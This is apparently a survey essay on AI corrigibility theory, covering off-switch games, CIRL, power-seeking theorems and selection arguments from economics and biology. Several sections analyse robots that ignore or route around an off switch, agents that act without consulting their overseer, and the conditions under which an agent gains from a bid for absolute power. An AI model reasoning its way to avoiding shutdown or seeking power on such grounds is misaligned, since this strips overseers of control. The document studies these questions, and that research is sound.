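Garber and colleagues show with a second example that informing the human does not always make the assistant defer more. The computer now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or B, with all six combinations equally likely.

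| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

When the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait, for an average payoff of 1. If the human sees the whole number, always waiting would average 7/6. But the assistant can average 4/3 by running type A code without asking and waiting with type B, since the human now knows to refuse type B only on version 1.0. The extra information raises the payoff and halves how often the assistant waits.

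Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the assistant less information can make it defer less. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss, but adding one message to a limited vocabulary can turn an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does.

In all these examples, bypassing the switch is good for the human as measured by the game's payoffs. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may omit some of what people want, perhaps including the wish to stay in charge. They also leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The examples therefore prove that rationality and shared goals don't guarantee deference, but they don't show that failures of deference are common or harmful.

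### A robot with the wrong goal

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a robot that, unlike those considered so far, doesn't understand what the human's utility might be. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a framework in which a robot learns a person's goals from what the person does. A risky action is worth 2 to one type of human and −50 to another, equally likely type. A safe action is worth 1 to both. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot read the −50 as +54.

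The faulty robot is uncertain only about whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing the human says can change its choice. In 5% of cases that choice gives the human −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever the human does. Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to obey does not change this result.

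The earlier proof fails because the robot assigns zero probability to the truth. The risk to the human still grows smoothly with the probability ε of a fault, since the human's best achievable average payoff is 1.5 − 25.5ε, which is positive until ε reaches about 6%. But this average combines robots that defer to the human with robots that don't, and the human needs the switch most when the robot is faulty.

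Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down on command. The human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one ignores the first order but must obey the second and earns 0. The expected value is +0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the off switch, the expected value becomes negative again.

Two fixes for this also have problems. A large reward for shutting down makes the working robot shut down too, so the average is zero. The other fix gives the robot, on shutdown, whatever reward it would otherwise have expected. This works if avoiding the switch reduces the robot's reward even slightly, but fails if avoiding it brings a slight gain, for example because the robot can reuse the switch's parts. As in the table of incentives, a tiny difference in reward decides the robot's choice, but here the human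 may lose 50 as a result.

In a comment on the post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022), Gleave replies that every method can fail if implemented wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. ("Corrigibility" means willingness to accept correction or shutdown.) That is a fair defence of the theorem, but Carey's point is about what people should rely on. They need an off switch most when other safeguards have failed, so it should depend on one small part that engineers can verify, not on the robot's entire model of human values.

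### Many rounds and costly questions

Freedman and Gleave also relax the assumptions that the game lasts one round and that the robot loses nothing by asking the human. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, worth −1 and +1. The robot proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game, it would shut down. With 99 rounds left, the other action might still be useful, so the robot stays on, does nothing for a round and then proposes that action.

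Deference failed because the human had too few possible answers, and adding one restores it. If the human can also answer "wait", meaning "don't do that, but stay on", a rational human says "shut down" only when no remaining action is worth taking, so the robot has no reason to disobey.

If each question reduces the robot's utility by c, the robot asks a rational human only when Δ is at least c. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, it acts without asking whenever c is above 0.0042. Some of this is welcome, since a household robot shouldn't ask permission before it picks up each mug. A robot that is certain of its action's utility gains nothing by waiting for a rational human, so it does not ask if c is above zero.

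Cost and human error can also together reverse the robot's choice when neither would alone. With μ = 1 and σ = 1, the incentive to wait for a rational human is 0.083, and human noise of β = 0.25 lowers it to 0.059. If asking has a cost of 0.07, the robot will still ask the rational human but not the noisy one.

Freedman and Gleave suggest that deference "may fail gracefully". When their robots disobey, they usually pause or gather information, and are unlikely to carry out the action the human has just rejected. This is reassuring about robots whose beliefs about the human are roughly right, but Carey's faulty robot does carry out the rejected action.

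### Preferences that leave some options unranked

The human in the original game can rank any two outcomes. Real people often care about several things at once, such as cost and speed, and can't say how much of one they would trade for the other. Benavoli and colleagues give the human several utility functions and count one option as better only if it dominates the other, for example by being both cheaper and faster.

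If the human is rational, no alternative ever dominates deferring, whether or not the robot is uncertain. If the human makes errors, some alternative always dominates deferring when the robot is certain, but when the robot is uncertain, whether one does depends on the case. This resembles the original result but is weaker, because it no longer guarantees that the robot will wait. For example, if waiting is better on speed and acting is better on cost, neither dominates, and the theory allows the robot to do either.

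In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) warn that developers commonly train language models on people's choices between two answers, without an option to say that the answers are incomparable. People forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes complete preferences will interpret this inconsistency as noise. In the original game, a robot that attributes more noise to people has less reason to wait for them.

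For shutdown, they give the instruction lexical priority, so no gain on the task can outweigh it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, similarly ranks deference and keeping the switch usable above the task reward. Nayebi proves that this ranking secures deference in a one-round game where the human has limited information, and extends the guarantee to agents with small errors in their learned goals and their planning.

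Such a ranking removes the near-ties that make choices fragile. It also fits Carey's advice to rely on a small part of the system, provided that engineers can define and verify that part. But the robot then defers even when it has good reason not to. For example, a car built this way would obey the toddler.

### More than one robot

Agrawal and colleagues ask whether two robots that would each defer alone still defer together. They do if the joint result of their actions is worth the sum of the separate results, a finding Agrawal and colleagues call "knife-edge". With σ = 1 and β = 1, a robot defers if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. A robot that expects 0.4 defers, but if acting alongside the other robot adds 0.15, it expects 0.55 and no longer defers.

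That description is too strong for robots well inside the limit. In the additive case, waiting is strictly the best reply to anything the other robot does, so a small enough interaction doesn't change that. With an expected value of 0.4, the robot in the example would still wait if the interaction added 0.05. Any interaction does, however, break the exact match between robots that defer alone and robots that defer together.

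Larger interactions are easy to find. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%. Either agent alone would ask the manager, since waiting is worth 0.49 and acting 0.48. When both are present, they launch without asking, because an agent that waits risks letting the manager run only the other campaign, which it thinks is harmful. Their expected payoffs are then −0.10 and 0.10, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 if both waited.

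### Which assumptions the conclusion needs

The table lists each assumption of the original game and how relaxing it affects the conclusion that the robot waits. The last row comes from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who note that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide.

| Assumption | Replacement | Does the robot still wait? |
|---|---|---|
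| The human is rational | Noise β, with a normal belief | Yes, if σ² ≥ 2\|μ\|β |
| The robot is uncertain | Certainty | Indifferent with a rational human, never with a noisy one |
| The robot updates perfectly | Approximate updating | Often, if it keeps a measure of uncertainty |
| The human knows all the robot knows | Private information | Not always, even with a rational human |
| The robot's model of human values includes the truth | A sign error | Not when the error is present |
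| There is one round | Many rounds | Yes, if the human is rational and can also say "wait" |
| Asking is free | A cost c per question | Only if the incentive to wait is at least c |
| The human can rank all outcomes | Several utility functions | With a rational human it may, but needn't |
| There is one robot | Two robots | Yes if their effects add up, otherwise not always |
| The human is the only source of information | Other sources | Possibly not |

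## Power-seeking theorems without perfect optimality

The robot in the off-switch game wants whatever the person wants, which gives it some reason to leave the switch alone, but a machine with its own goals might have no such reason. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that an agent with almost any final goal has a reason to keep running, gather resources and keep its options open, because these help it achieve that goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The best-known proof of a version of this claim assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, so it matters whether the conclusion depends on that assumption.

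### Most goals, counted by swapping rewards

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied Markov decision processes in which an agent moves among a finite number of states, always sees which state it is in, and gets a reward that depends on the state. Informally, they proved that if one action leads to a copy of everything another action leads to, plus more, then for most reward functions the best policy takes the action with more options.

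They define an agent's power in a state s as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr]$$

V* is the highest total reward the agent can get from s when each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

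Optimal agents don't necessarily seek power in this sense. In one small environment, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second is optimal twice as often. This can happen because power is the average value of the best available future, while the theorem is about how often an action is optimal.

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take any reward function r and list every function that results from reassigning its rewards among the states. They call this list the orbit of r. Their result about shutdown concerns an agent that maximizes average reward over an unlimited future, for which only the long-run share of time in each state matters. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run patterns that the agent could settle into. D contains a copy of D′ if swapping some pairs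 of states turns every pattern in D′ into a pattern in D. Provided that the agent's other worthwhile patterns don't involve the same states, every r satisfies

$$\#\{r' \in \text{orbit}(r) : D \text{ has an optimal pattern, } D' \text{ has none}\} \;\ge\; \#\{r' \in \text{orbit}(r) : D' \text{ has one, } D \text{ has none}\}$$

Modellers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. D′ then contains one pattern, and any other state where the agent could settle supplies a copy of it. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of other patterns. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, although few resemble the game's own score.

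### Four outcomes and eight ways to choose

Suppose the delivery robot can either switch itself off for good or drive away and settle permanently at one of three depots. We draw the utilities of these four outcomes independently from one continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so an optimal robot avoids shutdown with probability 3/4. Counting an orbit gives the same answer, because there are 24 ways to assign four different utilities to the four outcomes, and shutdown gets the highest in 6 of them. If the utilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 1/2 once it is off and 3/4 while it can still choose among the depots.

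The robot could instead follow any rule that treats the four outcomes alike, even one that doesn't always pick the best outcome. Under such a rule, swapping two outcomes' utilities also swaps the probabilities of choosing them. Because the utilities all come from the same distribution, the robot chooses each outcome with the same probability on average. The four averages add up to 1, so each is a quarter. This argument doesn't require the robot to prefer high utilities to low ones.

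The outcomes have utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the table gives the robot's chance of switching off for each utility that shutdown could have.

| Rule | Shutdown worth 3 | Worth 2 | Worth 1 | Worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best outcome | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Pick the worst outcome | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
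| Pick with probability proportional to e^utility | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% | 25% |
| Draw two outcomes at random and keep the better | 44% | 31% | 19% | 6% | 25% |
| Pick any outcome at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Pick a branch at random, then the best outcome on it | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always switch off | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Picking a branch at random keeps the robot running only half the time because it gives equal probability to the two actions, not to the four outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, compare this difference to the one between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination. The gap widens on a longer route. If the robot passes ten junctions and one of the two actions at each switches it off, random actions leave it running in about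 one in a thousand trials. For the 75% figure to hold, the robot therefore has to be competent enough to reach whichever outcome its rule selects, but it doesn't have to choose optimally.

Small errors in optimization also do little damage. With utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, imagine a robot that always gets within ε of the best utility but switches off whenever that margin allows. It switches off if no depot beats shutdown by more than ε, which has probability

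$$\int_0^1 \min(1,\,u+\varepsilon)^3\,du = \varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon^4}{4}$$

The figure is 26% for ε = 0.01 and 35% for ε = 0.1. If the robot instead stays on whenever the margin allows, the figures are 24% and 16%. The result changes gradually in both directions as ε grows. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related theorem that extends power-seeking from optimal policies to policies within ε of optimal.

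### Retargetable decision-makers

Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a property they call retargetability. A decision rule has an adjustable setting θ, such as a utility function, and chooses between a set of outcomes A and a larger set B. The rule is retargetable from A to B in n ways if n different permutations each turn any setting that favours A into one that favours B, without ever producing the same setting twice. The proof works by counting settings within an orbit, the set of all settings produced by permuting θ. Each setting in the orbit that favours A yields n separate settings that favour B, so settings that favour B are at least n times as common. B is therefore at least as likely as A in at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit.

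For the robot, A is shutdown and B contains the depots. Swapping shutdown's utility with each depot's in turn gives three permutations, so n is 3 and the share is 3/4. The rule in the last row of the table is not retargetable, because changing the utilities never stops that robot from switching off.

A training process can also be retargetable, with the reward function as its setting. Turner and Tadepalli's example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, an early deep-learning method, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could make it seek anything outside. Suppose a better method can explore three more rooms, and each item in the player's inventory at the end earns a fixed reward. If the method trains a player that stays in the first room for the key, swapping the rewards for keys and swords makes it train a player that leaves to get a sword. Turner and Tadepalli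 speculate that more impressive training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable ones will produce agents that seek power over people for most reward functions.

Capability matters because it determines how many outcomes an agent can reach. If the robot couldn't open the locks on two of the three depots, it would have only one alternative to shutdown, and the figure would fall from three quarters to one half. Turner and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an optimal agent has more power on one branch but a bounded agent can use more of the options on the other.

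### Whether training draws goals evenly

The theorems give every reassignment of rewards the same weight. But Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some reassignments are more likely than others.

We can calculate how much the robot's result depends on even weights. Suppose developers add b to the utility of shutdown, with all four utilities otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1. The robot then switches off with probability b + (1 − b⁴)/4, which is the formula for the near-optimal robot with b in place of ε. This probability reaches one half when b is about 0.25. With 1,000 depots instead of three, b would have to be about 0.5, so having more than 300 times as many depots only doubles the required bonus. A bonus of 1 guarantees shutdown for any number of depots.

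The developers must also succeed with every robot. If training gives nine robots in ten a bonus of 1 and leaves the tenth with a goal drawn uniformly at random, 7.5% of all robots avoid shutdown with three depots, and almost 10% do with 1,000.

A trained system's goal can also differ from its reward function. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward adjusts a network during training but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. They think it plausible, though speculative, that different rewards would instil different internal goals.

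Turner has since gone further, writing that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about alignment. Richard Ngo had argued early on that they were the wrong thing to study, since an optimal policy is a cheat sheet that looks like skill only in very simple cases. Turner replied that a spherical cow is a reasonable first model if the modeller then asks which differences from real cows matter. Ngo answered that this cow had infinite mass, so it seemed to roll downhill when really the bottom of the hill was falling into it. Turner now says that Ngo was right and that ignoring the objection was a serious error. Turner also regrets that the first paper treated reward as what a trained agent wants.

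These doubts don't affect the mathematics, and Turner still thinks that retargetability might apply to realistic systems, especially ones that plan with goals they represent internally. But the even draw now has to describe the goals that networks might learn rather than the rewards developers might write down. Ngo suggested, for instance, that rules of conduct might be much easier for networks to learn than planning for outcomes. A robot that had learned the rule "switch off when told" would behave as in the last row of the table whenever someone told it to switch off, whatever its reward function had been.

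### How much ignorance about goals can predict

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, still assumes that agents maximize expected utility, but doubts the common argument that they must do so to avoid exploitation. Tarsney makes weaker assumptions about agents' goals. The paper's "random agent" has a utility function drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, rules out no utility function, and almost never makes all outcomes equally good. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent.

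In the four-outcome case, dropping independence makes little difference. If one outcome is always strictly best, the robot still avoids shutdown 3/4 of the time. It is most likely to shut down if three outcomes always tie for best. Shutdown is then among them 3/4 of the time, and when it is, the robot tosses a coin to choose between its two actions, so it shuts down 3/8 of the time. Under any distribution of Tarsney's kind, the robot therefore stays on with a probability between 5/8 and 3/4.

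Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If a robot that stayed on could still switch off later without penalty, it would have every option of a robot that was already off, plus others, and Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely to stay on. In the depot example, a robot that stays on gives up the option of shutdown, so the comparison works only after swapping shutdown with a depot. In such cases, Tarsney guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger range, because it may never want the extra lotteries.

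Many choices have no such ranking. Suppose a lottery will pick one of the robot's four outcomes, and the robot can influence it in one of two ways. A veto rules out one outcome and gives each of the others a 1/3 chance. A boost raises one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leaves each of the others with a 1/6 chance.

| Robot's goal | Chance of success with the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome except one will do | 1 | 5/6 |
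| Only one outcome will do | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily satisfied robot takes the veto, and a demanding one takes the boost. Neither option gives more power in a sense that predicts what random agents will choose, because that depends on which kind of goal is more common. Tarsney proves more generally that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will prefer.

An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. This is because no maximizer can do better than that, whatever its goals. Suppose a bid for absolute power succeeds with probability p and otherwise leads to the agent's worst outcome. If the best outcome is worth 1, the worst is worth 0 and the agent can expect v without trying, it should try when p is greater than v. The bid therefore needs a more than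 50% chance of success if v is 0.5, and more than 95% if v is 0.95. By continuity, power that is close to absolute is almost as attractive to the agent.

Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict the most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless they already have very good prospects or trying to get it would require very large sacrifices. It may predict little in a world of many rivals, where nobody can get close to such power. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and leaves open the possibility that their values will make them uninterested in power or safe to trust with it.

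### What the risk argument needs

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even a true version of instrumental convergence may be too weak to support fears of catastrophe. Agents won't necessarily pursue power just because it would help with many goals. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things. And an agent that pursues some power may stop well short of taking over. The argument for catastrophic risk depends on what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

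An informal argument for this claim starts from the premise that people are likely to deploy misaligned systems. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but threatens nobody. The usual evidence for more serious misalignment comes from simple systems, such as an agent that was tasked with leaving few visibly dry tomatoes and responded by putting a bucket over its head. Language models understand instructions much better. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That answer is evidence that the model can recognize a bad plan, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do in the middle of a long task when nobody has pointed out the problem.

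Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems of Turner and colleagues support the premise that agents will avoid shutdown, not the premise that they will try to disempower humanity. An agent that avoids shutdown would be hard to stop if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but it might equally want to stay on to save whales. The four-outcome example illustrates this, since all three depots could be harmless. If one depot stood for seizing control of the city, an even draw would give it a probability of a quarter, but only because we chose to list the seizure as one of four outcomes. Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others.

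Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent could never leave. Suppose the robot's off state becomes nine states in which it counts different sheep. With twelve independent utilities, the best outcome is in Dreamland nine times in twelve, so the reasoning that predicted shutdown avoidance now predicts that three quarters of robots will choose Dreamland. A sensible robot might value all nine states equally, which brings the figure back to one quarter. But a robot might also value the three depots equally, and then the original figure for avoiding shutdown falls from three quarters to one half.

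A defender of the theorems can reply that the world outside Dreamland varies in more ways that an agent might care about. That is plausible, but counting the states in a model can't establish what agents care about.

The remaining objection is that an agent acts on its actual values, not on permutations of them. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street, and adding robbery, blackmail and murder to his options does not make him appreciably more likely to harm her. The calculation with the bonus b supports this objection where training reliably favours the safe outcome, since even 1,000 alternatives can't outweigh a large enough preference. It supports the objection less where training sometimes fails, because a robot without the preference becomes more likely to avoid shutdown as alternatives are added.

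Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tarsney defends a claim about agents whose goals are unknown, and Thorstad denies that such claims establish what real agents will probably do. They differ more over what would justify concern. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, and a much lower chance could matter if many developers build such agents. If twenty agents each had an independent 5% chance of seeking catastrophic power, the chance that at least one did would be about 64%. A risk argument therefore doesn't need to show, as Thorstad demands, that power-seeking is probable across a wide range of agents. But the 5% would have to come from evidence about how training shapes goals, which the theorems don't provide.

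## Whether selection produces near-optimal agents

Applying a theorem about ideal agents to real ones requires a reason to think the real ones are close to ideal. One such reason is a selection argument, which doesn't require knowing how the agents work internally. If competition, evolution or training removes agents that behave suboptimally, the survivors should act as if they were ideal, even if they only follow habits. Economists have debated this argument since 1950, biologists have their own version, and AI researchers have adapted it to machines.

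### Firms that act as if they maximize

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed that economists stop assuming that firms maximize profits and ask which firms survive. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, without knowing that only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving after the others run out of petrol. If the stations move to another road, the pattern of travel changes, even though no traveller changes course.

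Milton Friedman made the stronger claim in 1953 that firms behave as if they maximized their expected returns. He compared them to expert billiard players, who make their shots as if they had solved the equations of motion, since otherwise they wouldn't be experts. He argued that a firm that maximizes returns, even by habit or chance, prospers and expands, while other firms lose resources.

Alchian's argument doesn't show that selection produces near-optimal firms. A firm survives if it makes a profit, which only requires it to be better than its actual competitors. Alchian compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that selection therefore can't pick a maximizer if no firm is one.

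Firms can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may likewise have been lucky, and we can't judge whether it was without knowing how many firms started.

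Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls testing Friedman's claim in a 1964 doctoral thesis, using simple models of an evolving industry. Whether the claim held depended on several assumptions that Friedman hadn't mentioned. Winter and Richard Nelson later built a model in which maximizers do take over, but its prices are fixed and every firm has the same technology. They also noted that the most profitable rule can depend on market conditions. Blume and Easley explain that once prices respond to what firms do, a firm's profits depend on which other firms hold the capital, so the selection process may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

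Selection is also very weak when a firm's choices are nearly optimal. The overcharging firm in the earlier example lost only 0.04% of its profit. Suppose an ideal competitor earns 5% a year on its capital and both firms reinvest all their profits. The overcharging firm earns 4.998%, so the ideal firm needs about 36,000 years to double in size relative to it. Selection would therefore do almost nothing to correct the overcharging firm's 2% shortfall in sales.

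When profits are uncertain, maximizing them can make a firm fail. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms that maximize the expected value of the dividends they pay their owners. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, so a run of losses eventually uses the reserve up, while firms that pay out less last longer.

### Traders who bet on a coin

The selection argument works best in financial markets. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. In each round, traders buy tickets that pay out on heads and tickets that pay out on tails. Traders with logarithmic utility divide their money between the two in proportion to their beliefs. One trader puts the chance of heads at 60%, and another puts it at 50%.

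They start with equal wealth. Each head multiplies the accurate trader's wealth, relative to the other's, by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is

$$0.6\ln 1.2 + 0.4\ln 0.8 \approx 0.020$$

On a typical path of 500 rounds, with 300 heads and 200 tails, the accurate trader ends up about 24,000 times as rich as the less accurate one. The price of a heads ticket is the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it rises from 0.55 to almost exactly 0.6. The market then looks as if everyone knew the coin's true odds. After 50 rounds, though, the less accurate trader still has a 23% chance of being ahead.

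This pattern extends beyond coins and logarithmic utility. A market is complete if people can bet on every possible event. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed for one class of complete markets that if some traders have correct beliefs and all are equally patient, only traders whose beliefs become correct survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to all complete markets, provided the economy's total resources stay within bounds. Attitudes to risk don't affect who survives, as long as traders will do almost anything to avoid ruin.

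That last condition excludes some ideal agents. If heads tickets cost 0.55, a trader who maximizes expected wealth bets everything on heads each round and has a 99.4% chance of losing it all within ten rounds.

Equal patience also matters. Suppose the accurate trader spends 4% of their wealth each round and the inaccurate trader spends 1%. The logarithm of the ratio of the inaccurate trader's wealth to the accurate trader's then grows by about 0.011 per round, and the inaccurate trader eventually owns nearly everything.

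The market also does not reward good reasoning as such. A third trader might start out thinking that every bias of the coin is equally likely and update perfectly by Bayes' rule. After 500 typical rounds, this learner is about 1,300 times as rich as the trader who believes 0.5, but has only about one eighteenth of the wealth of the trader who believed 0.6 from the start and never learned anything. Blume and Easley prove a similar general result, that Bayesians with fewer quantities to estimate do better, provided their prior includes the truth.

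Selection can also make prices worse. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and two equally rich traders believe the probability is 0.5 and 0.7. The price of heads starts at 0.6, which is exactly right. But the log wealth of the trader who believes 0.5 grows faster than the other's by about 0.002 per round on average. In the very long run that trader takes all the wealth, and the price ends up at 0.5. In later work, Blume and Easley add that the survival conditions in the earlier papers are necessary but not sufficient, so a trader can meet them and still vanish.

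These results assume complete markets, but real markets allow bets on only some events. If optimists bid up the price of an asset, traders with accurate beliefs expect a poor return on it. If those traders cannot bet against the optimists, they may sensibly save less, and their share of the wealth can shrink to zero.

An even simpler case has a single investment that grows by 44% or not at all, with equal chances. Two traders have utility equal to the square root of what they consume, and both weight each round 0.88 times as much as the one before. An accurate trader does best by saving 93.7% of their wealth each round, while an optimist who puts the chance of growth at 60% saves 97.1%. Because both hold the same investment, luck affects them equally, and the optimist is certain to be about 37 times as rich after 100 rounds. If they could also trade a ticket that paid out when the investment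 failed to grow, the accurate trader could profit from the optimist's error.

### Dominated strategies that survive

Competition may not find the best strategy, and it may not even eliminate one that does worse than some other strategy in every situation. Game theorists call such a strategy strictly dominated, and Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010) proved in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics* that it often survives.

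Their simplest example is rock-paper-scissors in a large population, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −2. They add a fourth strategy, Twin, which does exactly what Scissors does but always scores d less. Each player occasionally gets a chance to switch strategies.

What happens to Twin depends on how players switch. If they only copy one another, and copy more successful players more often, the population follows what biologists call the replicator dynamic. With x_S and x_T for the shares playing Scissors and Twin,

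$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_S}{x_T} = d$$

so Twin dies out relative to Scissors at a steady rate. Now suppose players also consider strategies that nobody around them uses, and switch at a rate proportional to what they would gain. The population then cycles endlessly, because whichever strategy is common makes another one profitable. When Paper is common, players leave it for both Scissors and Twin. If Scissors would gain a Paper player 1 and d is 0.1, Twin would gain them 0.9, so Twin picks up nine new players for every ten that Scissors does. Before the Twin players have all moved to Scissors, the cycle brings more.

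Hofbauer and Sandholm calculated how large the handicap can be. The first column is for players who compare a strategy's payoff with the population's average payoff, and the second is for players who compare it with their own payoff.

| Share that Twin keeps returning to | Largest d, comparing with the average | Largest d, comparing with one's own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 0.14 | 0.31 |
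| At least 5% | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| At least 1% | 0.22 | 0.66 |

A strategy can therefore be worse by almost two thirds of the value of a win and still have 1% of the population return to it.

Their general theorem needs only four conditions: behavior changes continuously with payoffs, better strategies tend to grow faster, the population comes to rest only at a Nash equilibrium (where nobody can gain by switching), and players sometimes discover an unused strategy that would be best. For any process that meets these conditions, there is a game in which a dominated strategy survives. Pure copying doesn't meet the last condition, and always switching to the exact best response doesn't meet the first. But Hofbauer and Sandholm found that Twin survives in a similar game if players copy 90% of the time and compare strategies directly the other 10%. The elimination result can therefore fail when the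 process changes slightly. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) adds that dominated strategies can survive under copying alone if the way players copy favours rare or common strategies.

Alchian worried that the best variant might never appear. In Hofbauer and Sandholm's models, the discovery of new strategies should help with that problem, but it also keeps leading some players to a dominated strategy. The result depends on the population continuing to cycle between strategies, since dominated strategies disappear if it settles down. Hofbauer and Sandholm accept that people can refuse to play a strategy they recognize as dominated, but doubt that people will always recognize one in a large and complicated game.

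### Why genes can stop short of the best genotype

Biologists who use optimality models, such as the one for the sex ratio, usually assume that selection has brought animals close to the best behavior available. The biologist Alan Grafen set out to justify this assumption with proofs that connect changes in gene frequencies to optimization. One result is that if selection isn't changing any gene frequencies, and no possible mutant could spread, then every individual is behaving optimally.

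In 2014, the philosophers Samir Okasha and Cédric Paternotte objected that such links hold even when genetics severely limits what selection can achieve. The links therefore don't show that selection will bring organisms to the optimum.

Heterozygote advantage is the standard example of such a limit. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and a, and individuals with one copy of each have fitness 1. Those with two copies of A have fitness 1 − s, and those with two copies of a have fitness 1 − t. With random mating, selection stops changing the frequency p of A when

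$$p = \frac{t}{s+t}, \qquad\text{where mean fitness is}\qquad \bar{w} = 1 - \frac{st}{s+t}$$

If two copies of A reduce fitness by s = 0.1 and two copies of a reduce it by t = 0.8, the frequency of A, p, settles at about 0.89 and mean fitness at about 0.91. Only about 20% of each generation are born with the best genotype, one copy of each version, while 79% have two copies of A and about 1% have two copies of a. Even when both parents have the best genotype, on average only half their children inherit it. The sickle-cell gene works roughly like this where malaria is common, because one copy protects against malaria and two cause a serious blood disease.

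Selection still reaches 0.91, the highest mean fitness that random mating allows with these two versions. Grafen's theorem also still holds, because a mutant that always produced the mixed type could spread. Such a mutant could arise if both versions ended up on the same chromosome. Gene duplications have done this in the mosquito *Culex pipiens*, joining a normal copy of a gene to one that confers insecticide resistance. But until a suitable mutation arises, most of the population stays below the optimum.

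When payoffs depend on what others do, selection can lower the average payoff. In the Hawk-Dove game with V = 2 and C = 10, an all-dove population averages 1 per contest. Hawks invade it, and at the stable mixture of hawks and doves, both average 0.8.

### Money pumps and the coherence debate

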